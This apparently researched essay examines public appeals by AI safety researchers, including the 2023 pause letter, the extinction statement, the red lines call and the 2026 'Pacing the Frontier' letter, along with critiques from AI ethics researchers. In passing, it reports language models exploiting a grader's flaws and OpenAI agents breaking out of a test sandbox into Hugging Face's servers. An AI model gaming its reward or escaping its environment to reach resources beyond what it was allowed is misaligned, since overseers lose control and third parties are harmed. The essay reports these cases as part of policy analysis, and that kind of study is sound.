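# How AI safety researchers engage the public: specific requests to institutions and broad demands for a halt

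## Who speaks for AI safety, to whom, and by what means

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People in the field do much of their work out of public view, in code and technical papers, but many also address companies, governments and voters directly. Their requests range from an engineer asking one company to publish a test result before it releases a model to thousands of signatories asking the whole world to stop building more powerful systems. Many requests fall between these, and the same person may advise a ministry and, a few months later, sign a call for a ban.

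### The people and the institutions

No degree, licence or professional body defines who counts as an AI safety researcher. The term usually covers anyone who studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, whether at a company, a university, a nonprofit or a state institute. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics, admitting anyone who described their work as relevant. Of the 93, 32 did technical research, 26 studied how AI systems work among people and institutions, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical questions. About 71% worked in academia, and more than nine in ten lived in North America or Europe. The academic share probably reflects how participants were recruited more than the makeup of the field, since most invitations went to attendees of one conference.

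Safety researchers also lack a peer-reviewed conference of their own. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to collect many of the field's papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual authors. Much of the debate takes place on web forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Outsiders therefore have few of the usual signs that distinguish an established researcher from a confident commentator.

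Several kinds of institution are also involved. Frontier developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and employ many safety researchers. Outside evaluators such as METR, a Californian nonprofit, test what those models can do, usually with the developer's permission. State AI institutes test models on behalf of governments; Britain and the United States set up the first two in 2023. Regulators can compel developers to comply, which the institutes mostly cannot do. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information from developers and fine them. Campaign groups such as PauseAI organise volunteers to lobby and demonstrate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research and has drafted several of the best-known open letters, belongs partly with the researchers and partly with the campaigners.

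### The worry behind the statements

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists three dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The first two drive most of safety researchers' public statements.

Misuse is the easier risk to picture. Someone asks a model for help with attack software or a pathogen, the model can provide it, and the developer's safeguards fail to prevent this.

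Loss of control takes more explaining. Developers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the system's outputs score well on some measure, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. A system can score well without doing what its developers meant. In small-scale experiments, language models trained for long enough against an automated grader came to exploit the grader's flaws and got worse at the intended task. Such a failure is mostly a nuisance in a system that only answers questions, but it can affect the outside world in agents, which are AI systems that take actions on computers and networks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sealed environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information about the test.

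The larger fear is about systems much more advanced than these. If AI came to do most of the work of building its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, capabilities might rise faster than people could check them. Many researchers treat alignment, which means getting a system to behave as people intend, as the central problem. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. The Business Times quotes this passage in *‘Beyond our control’*.

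People in the field disagree about how likely any of this is. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared the concern in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating the risk as a fixed number, arguing that it depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, public pressure could reduce the risk by changing what developers do.

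Much published AI safety research deals with problems less extreme than human extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on slightly corrupted data. They warn that equating AI safety with preventing human extinction could exclude researchers with other reasons for working on safety, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. The review shows that the field is broad. It is weaker evidence of how researchers now divide their attention, because its search ended in November 2023, used "robust" as one of its main keywords, and left out the forums where people argue most about loss of control.

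### The channels

Some ways of reaching an audience depend on an institution that has agreed to listen. A developer can publish a technical report, as Anthropic did in August 2026 with a redacted account of the risks from its models. Governments can ask for advice. Thirty countries commissioned the first International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out evidence without recommending particular policies. Legislators can call witnesses. Amodei testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023 and still cites that testimony as part of Anthropic's case for regulation.

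Other ways of speaking out require no invitation. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, a scorecard in which a panel of experts gives developers letter grades. In July 2026, leading staff of the largest AI companies used an open letter to ask the US government to slow development so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a book-length case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Staff can also speak out when they resign. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and criticised both companies for pursuing self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without adequate safeguards. Protest requires the fewest credentials.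 In September 2025 an activist, Guido Reichstadter, held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

### From the 2015 letter to the appeals of 2026

The Future of Life Institute drafted the first widely noticed open letter of this kind for the AI research community, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of January 2015, and made it public on 12 January. The four-paragraph letter did not ask anyone to stop anything. A twelve-page companion document listed research priorities and grouped the technical work under four headings: verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control (can people still fix a system that turns out wrong?). It also covered nearer-term questions, such as how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of a major accident against a large chance of a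 minor one.

More than 150 people signed at first, among them Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind, and the total later passed 8,000. Max Tegmark, the physicist who circulated the text, wanted wording that could hold two camps together: those who thought superintelligent AI might threaten humanity's existence, and those, like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought that alarmed press coverage was maligning the field. A request for research suited both. Money followed the same year, when the institute awarded $6.5 million in grants. Later appeals asked for more:

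- March 2023: Signatories of another Future of Life Institute letter asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety.
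- January 2025: Bengio's group published the first International AI Safety Report.
- September 2025: More than 200 public figures and experts asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" for AI.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it.
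- July 2026: Company staff sent their letter to the US government.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman agreed within hours.
- 29 September 2026: Leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, as VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, recount.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei outlined a law to control the pace of development, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI.

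Over these years, the audience changed more than the speakers did. DeepMind's founders also signed in 2015, but that letter was from researchers to other researchers. By November 2026, the head of a frontier developer was asking the US Congress for binding rules on his own industry. VandeHei and Allen observe that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks after his September essay.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

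Some researchers who study harm from AI don't accept that the safety field speaks for them. AI ethics developed in the same years as AI safety but had different origins. Bo and colleagues describe the safety field as forming in the mid-2010s around alignment and drawing on writing about existential risk by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ethics researchers came from a longer tradition of studying how algorithms affect society, and gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible harm. Some of them criticised the safety field's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. They thought these ties made the field uniform in outlook and closed to outsiders.

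Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this difference in the two fields' vocabulary when they compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Only the ethics papers used words for racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition or a person's lack of recourse against an automated decision. Catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) came up only in the safety papers. Researchers in both fields worried about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They also compete for the same attention and funding, and the public sees their division in this competition. Within days of the March 2023 letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, all known for work on the harms of language models, replied that talk of a future apocalypse distracts from what companies are doing to people now.

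Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the two groups deal with each other. The counts below come from the 3,536 papers whose full text they could obtain.

| Mode | What it looks like | Possible gain | Possible cost | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | One side tries to discredit the other | Exposes whose evidence counts as authoritative | Slides into personal attack | 32 |
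| Disengagement | Researchers decline to address the dispute | Keeps technical work moving | Leaves caricatures of the other side standing | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Both sides share venues and keep separate agendas | Presents a united front to regulators | Problems that belong to both go unattended | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Both sides map their disagreements and work jointly where they can | Joint evaluations, standards or policy proposals | Not always feasible or desirable | 59 |

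To get these counts, the two authors had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales: how directly it engaged with the other field's positions, and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They then checked 272 papers by hand. Their agreement with the model was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 on the first scale and 0.38 on the second (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the second pair of figures is not an independent check.

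The 95.4% share for disengagement needs even more caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but any paper with two low scores counts as disengaged, including a paper on image classifiers whose authors had no reason to mention fairness. Most of that share may therefore reflect ordinary specialisation.

About 1.5% of ethics papers confronted the safety field, while 0.3% of safety papers confronted ethics. Some of the ethics authors argued that fears of losing control rest on abilities that AI systems often lack. Safety authors more often set ethical concerns beside their own without taking up the other field's arguments. The two fields engage each other most directly over whose values an AI system should follow. Between a quarter and three-eighths of the confronting and bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning or with how to train a system on human preferences,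 compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the confronting or bridging papers dealt with robustness against adversarial attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged ones.

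## What makes a request specific or broad

People who share a fear about AI can ask for very different things, and sometimes for almost nothing. A specific request names who should act, what they should do and how others could tell whether they did it. A broad demand calls for a sweeping change, such as a pause or a ban, and leaves most of the actors, steps or checks open. Many appeals fall somewhere between, and five questions help to place them:

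1. Who must act? An appeal to everyone gives no particular government or company a reason to reply.
2. What must they do? Two readers who disagree about AI should still be able to describe the same action.
3. When does the duty begin and end? Without a date or a triggering event, someone can agree to a request and never get round to it.
4. How would an outsider check it? People who cannot enter a developer's offices need something to look at, such as a published policy, a statute or an inspector's report.
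5. What would it cost the one who acts?

A request's cost doesn't measure its precision, since an exact request can be cheap or ruinous. But nobody can estimate what a duty would cost without knowing roughly what it involves, so a request whose cost can't be estimated has usually left something else unspecified. Cost also affects who will sign, because an employee risks little by supporting a measure that costs the employer nothing.

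### The wording of seven appeals

- The pause letter, 22 March 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signatories asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, starting immediately. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories a week later, and the letter's page has since shown 31,810.
- The extinction statement, 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* consists of one sentence, which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The page lists names without a total. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* put the number at more than 300 on the day of release.
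- The safe harbour letter, March 2024. Researchers who test AI models from outside asked developers for two promises, which Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* sets out. One was legal protection for good-faith testing. The other was protection against losing their accounts, with "independent reviewers" handling applications for access, in the wording that DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes. The organisers give a total of over 350 signatories in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.
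- The red lines call, September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two nonprofits, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The signatories urge governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The page counts more than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations.
- The superintelligence statement, 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and also "strong public buy-in". The statement's own page has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, presumably a later count.
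- The employees' letter, 28 July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), staff of frontier developers asked the US government to "support an international effort" that would produce the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The page now lists 1,386 signatories.
- The Senate letter, 16 September 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 19 other organisations and five individuals urged the US Senate to make sure that any AI law would "empower the government, not AI companies", to write "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

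The five questions get these answers:

| Appeal | Who must act? | What must they do? | When does the duty begin and end? | How would an outsider check it? | What would it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories don't | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months | Signatories want a verifiable pause but give no method | Half a year or more of frontier training |
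| Extinction statement (2023) | Nobody named | Treat the risk as a priority | No dates | No way to check | Nobody could say |
| Safe harbour letter (2024) | Companies that run generative AI models | Promise not to sue or suspend good-faith testers | No deadline; lasts as long as the policy | Read the company's terms | Little: some legal power, more criticism |
| Red lines call (2025) | Governments | Agree on prohibitions still to be chosen | Agreement by the end of 2026; no end date | See whether an agreement exists | Depends on the prohibitions |
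| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Nobody named | Prohibit development | No start date; ends when science and the public agree | No method given | Very high for companies pursuing it |
| Employees' letter (2026) | US government | Support work on tools for pacing | No dates | Hard: almost any support would count | Little at first |
| Senate letter (2026) | US Senate | Put binding standards, audits and room for state law into any AI framework | When it legislates; no end date | Read the bill | Developers lose the power to set their own rules |

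### How the answers compare

A company could grant the testers' request on its own by changing its terms of service. OpenAI did part of this before the letter came out, extending its existing protections to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute post. A laboratory could not satisfy the pause letter on its own, because the signatories wanted a pause that included "all key actors". One that stopped alone would have taken on the disadvantages of a pause without meeting the demand. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The superintelligence statement is not addressed to anyone. Presumably only governments could enforce a prohibition, but the statement does not specify which of them should act or whether one country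 should go first.

A request with a clear addressee can still be vague about the action. The pause letter set its limit at the power of GPT-4 without specifying whether to measure power by the computing used in training, test scores or something else. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 took, so rivals could not easily have used that measure. "Superintelligence" is even harder to define. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's statement describes systems that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch press release, which the institute's site now dates to the following March, uses a looser definition, "most cognitive tasks". A legislature that chose the looser definition would stop some systems that the stricter one would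 allow.

The organisers of the red lines call deliberately did not specify which red lines to adopt. Their FAQ gives examples, such as a rule against handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and another against systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, but they endorse none of these and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. The Senate letter specifies who should write the safety standards but not what the standards should require.

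The red lines call looks like the strictest of the seven texts on timing, since it is the only one that sets a calendar deadline. But the organisers' own list of next steps is less demanding. By the end of 2026, they hope for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement opening them. A government that had only started talks could therefore satisfy the organisers' list without meeting the terms that the signatories endorsed. The superintelligence statement does not say who would decide when its prohibition ends, how many scientists make a broad consensus, or who would measure public support. Conditional commitments, in which a developer promises to stop or add safeguards if a stated test result occurs, at least tie the duty to something that testers can observe.

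The safe harbour letter offers the best means of checking whether companies did what it asked, because its organisers published a chart rating the leading companies on the access they gave, the research they protected and how openly they enforced their rules. Anyone could later compare the companies' practices with that chart. But the promises cover only "good faith" research, which is hard to check, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide what that meant in their existing policies on security research. The organisers wanted to take that decision away from the companies. Independent reviewers would assess applications for access, and a researcher accused of hacking by a company could defend the work in court by showing that it had followed the rules for reporting flaws.

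Once a bill exists, anyone can check it against the Senate letter by seeing whether it gives the government power to set binding standards, makes independent audits compulsory, or overrides stronger state laws. It is much harder to tell whether the resulting standards reduce any risk, and the letter contains no guidance on that.

The pause letter asked far more of the laboratories than the testers' letter did. Yet in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reckoned that a six-month halt would have very little effect on the pace of progress, though it might delay the training of GPT-5, if that had begun, and perhaps of similar systems at Google or Anthropic. He valued the pause almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent. If he was right, the signatories were asking the laboratories for a large sacrifice that would directly gain little time.

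Nobody can estimate how restrictive the call for red lines would be until governments choose the lines. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches would require little change from the United States and China because, as the organisers note, both have already accepted the principle. A ban on systems that significantly improve themselves without explicit authorisation could affect the daily work of any developer that is automating its own research. Two governments could both support "red lines" while one had minor restrictions in mind and the other had major ones.

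### Breadth of concern and breadth of request

The extinction statement concerns about the largest danger possible but contains almost no request. A government could double its spending on AI safety or cut it to nothing and still say it treats preventing extinction as a priority.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately left an addressee and a deadline out of its one-sentence statement. Its preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the worry. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that this preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The statement could serve its purpose without an addressee or deadline, and adding either would have reduced the number of signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind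 could all sign because the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

The Senate letter starts from an equally large concern. Its signatories say that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and then ask for provisions that a reader could look for in a bill. Some organisations have supported both kinds of text. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety signed the Senate letter, and so did the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. We can therefore infer rather little about a group from the breadth of one text it published.

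The testers' letter makes a specific request based on a narrower concern. Its organisers wrote about flaws in models that millions of people already used, including bias, copyright problems and prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. None of the seven texts makes a broad demand based on a narrow concern, though campaigns elsewhere do, for instance when activists want to outlaw a whole technology because of one kind of harm.

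People who confuse how alarming an appeal sounds with how much it asks for can misjudge it. They may hear "extinction" and assume that the speaker wants to halt AI research, or hear "prohibition" and miss how much the speaker would allow. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the superintelligence statement, said in the launch press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures first. The statement is a ban in the ordinary sense, since it forbids an activity until two conditions hold. But Russell's description shows that a signatory can read a broad demand as considerably milder than its text.

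### Pacing the Frontier, the hard case

The employees' letter of July 2026 falls between a specific request and a broad demand. Its call to "support an international effort" is too vague to be a specific request, since it could mean a billion-dollar programme or a paragraph in a speech. The letter is also too modest to be a broad demand, because it doesn't ask anyone to change the speed of AI development.

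According to the signatories, leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could outrun human control. Society may then need time to respond, but competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone, and the means of slowing everyone together do not yet exist. The signatories therefore want governments to start building those means, but do not specify what they would be. An obvious candidate, which they do not mention, is a way for rival countries to verify how much computing each devotes to AI research.

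#### How it became a call for a slowdown

CNN's report on the letter had a headline about employees "calling for a slowdown", and opened by saying that they had urged the US government to slow the pace of development. The actual request, for tools, came in the next paragraph. Other outlets described the request more carefully. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, said that the letter was not a call to stop, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described it as a request for the ability to brake if necessary.

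CNN's version was wrong about the text, but the mistake is understandable. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. On the day the letter appeared, Sam Altman suggested in a podcast interview that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Anthropic told CNN that it welcomed agreement on tools to pace AI development, "including the ability to slow it". A journalist could reasonably conclude from these statements that the industry wanted to slow down, and some of the signatories did.

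The verb "pace" is also ambiguous, since it can mean to slow something down or to keep it from speeding up. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to stepping on the brakes. Eth compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car that is already doing 65 miles an hour, at least not unconditionally. On that reading, developers could pace AI while it advanced as quickly as it does today or even faster. The letter doesn't make clear which baseline its signatories had in mind.

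#### Why so many people could sign

According to Stan, 1,134 employees signed the letter on the first day, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi credits three drafting choices with widening support for the open letter. The drafters separated preparing to intervene from intervening, chose "pace" over older words such as "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and did not spell out the full extent of the danger. People could therefore sign without believing that it was already time to slow down or accepting any particular account of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

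Two other features of the text probably helped. It addresses a government, so employees could sign without accusing their own employer. It also presents the problem as competition, which implies that no company would have to fall behind its rivals. By contrast, an Anthropic or OpenAI employee who signed the pause letter in 2023 would have been asking the company to stop its main work.

This wording was broad enough for people with quite different views to sign, as their personal comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* page that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. The Decoder reports stronger doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good,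 but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Support was uneven across companies. Zvi reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask from the evening of 28 July, which set the number of signatures against each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

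| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough and include sales and office staff whom the organisers may never have approached. Zvi notes that the signatures came disproportionately from senior people and that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. We cannot infer from the tally what the other 96% thought, since people may decline to sign for many reasons besides disagreement.

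#### The companies' endorsement

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. In a statement quoted by Zvi, OpenAI said that AI might "at some point" speed up its own development so much that the world would have to pace it. The company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on the tools this would require. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond.

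Neither endorsement committed its company to a date, a sum of money or any change in its own training. That made the endorsements easy to give, and it added to the suspicion that the companies were advertising how powerful their products were or seeking rules that would suit them. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the programmer Robert O'Callahan (2026) rejects this suspicion. He writes that he signed because he agreed with the statement and that he believes everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if insiders really were this worried. His testimony is some evidence about the employees he knows, but it doesn't establish why the two companies endorsed the statement, since a company could support it out of self-interest even if its employees were sincere.

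#### Is the wording too weak?

A critic who wants AI development to slow down can object that the letter sets no standard the US government could fail to meet. Officials could convene a working group, call it support for an international effort, and claim to have met the letter's request, while the companies whose staff signed it went on automating their research at full speed. Zvi supports the letter but would go further. He would be more explicit about the threat to human survival, and he favours requiring laboratories to pass better safety tests. Any laboratory that could not pass would have to pause frontier training until it could. That request answers most of the five questions the letter leaves open.

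He defends the weaker text as about as strong as it could be without losing the people who signed it. He also thinks that tools for verifying and coordinating a slowdown take a long time to build, so governments that wait until they need them will either fail to coordinate or have to use much cruder methods. On this view a request to prepare is worth making even to an audience that would refuse a request to slow down. Zvi himself considered a forced slowdown premature before he learned of the Hugging Face attack, partly because the available tools were so poor.

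This defence is more persuasive about the choice to ask for preparation rather than a slowdown than about the missing details. The drafters could have limited the request to preparation and still named an agency, a budget or a date for a first working method of verification. Achiam's worry about sprawling governance and Schulman's preference for voluntary work suggest that these details would have driven away some signatories, but nobody tested a more specific version, so the number is unknown.

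Encode AI and Girish Sastry of Guidelight, who had helped to organise the earlier letter, signed the letter to the Senate seven weeks later. They were now asking for binding standards and compulsory audits, in terms that senators could accept or reject clause by clause as they drafted their bill. None of the 20 organisations that signed with them is a frontier developer.

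## What a signature means and what broad demands have changed

People who sign an open letter may believe its text, want to be heard, or expect someone to do what it asks, and any one of these can be true without the others. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, signed the employees' letter of 2026 although he doubted that deliberate pacing would work. Nobody met the broad demand for a halt in 2023, so signatories who expected one were wrong. For those who mainly wanted attention, success depends on what the attention led to.

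### Why people signed the pause letter

In the weeks after the pause letter's release, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed, and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried*. The two MIT students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then nearly every early signatory at MIT, because they could be sure those emails would arrive. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, including law professors, company heads and retired computer scientists.

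Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe that any signatory expected one. Some disagreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Others wanted a halt. James Koppel, a software researcher who feared extinction, thought that nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. But most contributors did not foresee the catastrophe that parts of the letter described, and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies.

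Their reasons for signing anyway concerned developers, regulators and the public. Many sympathised with the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Perilli doubted that people who believed they were about to build human-level AI would let a group of ethicists get in their way. Other signatories had regulators in mind. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. The public was the audience they agreed on most. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, would have been happy with publicity for the risks even if the moratorium failed. Vardi had a reason to sign even if he rejected most of the text, because he valued the letter as the first public statement in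 which many technology leaders held that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

The study has serious limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, and nobody peer-reviewed it. About a quarter of the people they emailed replied, MIT was overrepresented, and they did not set out to interview people who had declined to sign. Most interviews took place when it was already fairly clear that no pause was coming, so some interviewees may have played down their earlier hopes. Max Tegmark, the letter's organiser, may have done the same when he told The Guardian (2023), six months after the letter, that he had not expected it to stop the companies. The interviews show that some well-informed people signed without believing the text or expecting a pause, but we can't use them to estimate how many of the 30,000 or so signatories thought as Vardi did.

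Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, told the students that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he signed because on average it matched what he believed. This seems reasonable for small disagreements, but less convincing for someone who rejects almost every line, because readers take an expert's name as support for the claims above it. The organisers of the 2026 employees' letter reduced this problem by publishing some signatories' comments next to the text.

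### The objections of AI ethics researchers

The pause letter cited the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of language models, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a co-author. The four replied in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that the signatories had neglected the harm companies were already doing. Their examples were exploited workers, the taking of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

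Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection in more detail in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They matched each of the letter's warnings with a present problem. The signatories feared machine-made propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan thought careless reliance on false output was the greater danger. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to the signatories' question about whether we should automate away all the jobs, they pointed to artists who were already losing income to systems trained on their work. They matched the fear of losing control of civilisation with existing chatbots that leaked confidential details to anyone who phrased a prompt cleverly. A pause on new models would fix none of these problems.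 Sarah Myers West, in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, added that the focus on hypothetical risks drew attention away from regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately.

Some signatories shared these concerns. Winfield told Struckman and Kupiec how angry he was about the treatment of Kenyan content moderators, who did traumatic work for low pay without psychological support. This is good evidence against the claim that the signatories were indifferent to present harm. But his anger did not appear in the letter, which was what the ethics researchers were criticising.

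They also thought the letter exaggerated what AI systems could do. Gebru and her co-authors objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it encourages people to trust a chatbot's answers and to blame the machine for harm that its makers caused. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that a high score on an exam designed for humans is weak evidence of how useful a model is at work. These were fair criticisms of how people described GPT-4, but they have been less persuasive as reasons to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The point about responsibility still holds, since OpenAI built and ran those agents.

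The last objection concerned motives and who benefited. Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter set priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Kapoor and Narayanan thought it helped the companies it was meant to restrain, because warning that a product is terrifyingly powerful also advertises it. Fear of misuse also gives companies a reason to keep their models closed to outside researchers, and OpenAI had cited that fear when it withheld details of GPT-4.

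The pause letter is an odd advertisement, since its signatories wanted the companies to stop their most important work for six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) shows that they quoted OpenAI's own remark that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and added, "That point is now." However, the companies could ignore the request and still benefit from the publicity, which is roughly what happened.

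The objection is stronger against the extinction statement of May 2023, which the heads of three frontier developers signed without their companies giving anything up. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the history of technology gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself. Anyone who accepts this should be wary of a warning that presents those people as the experts.

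### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

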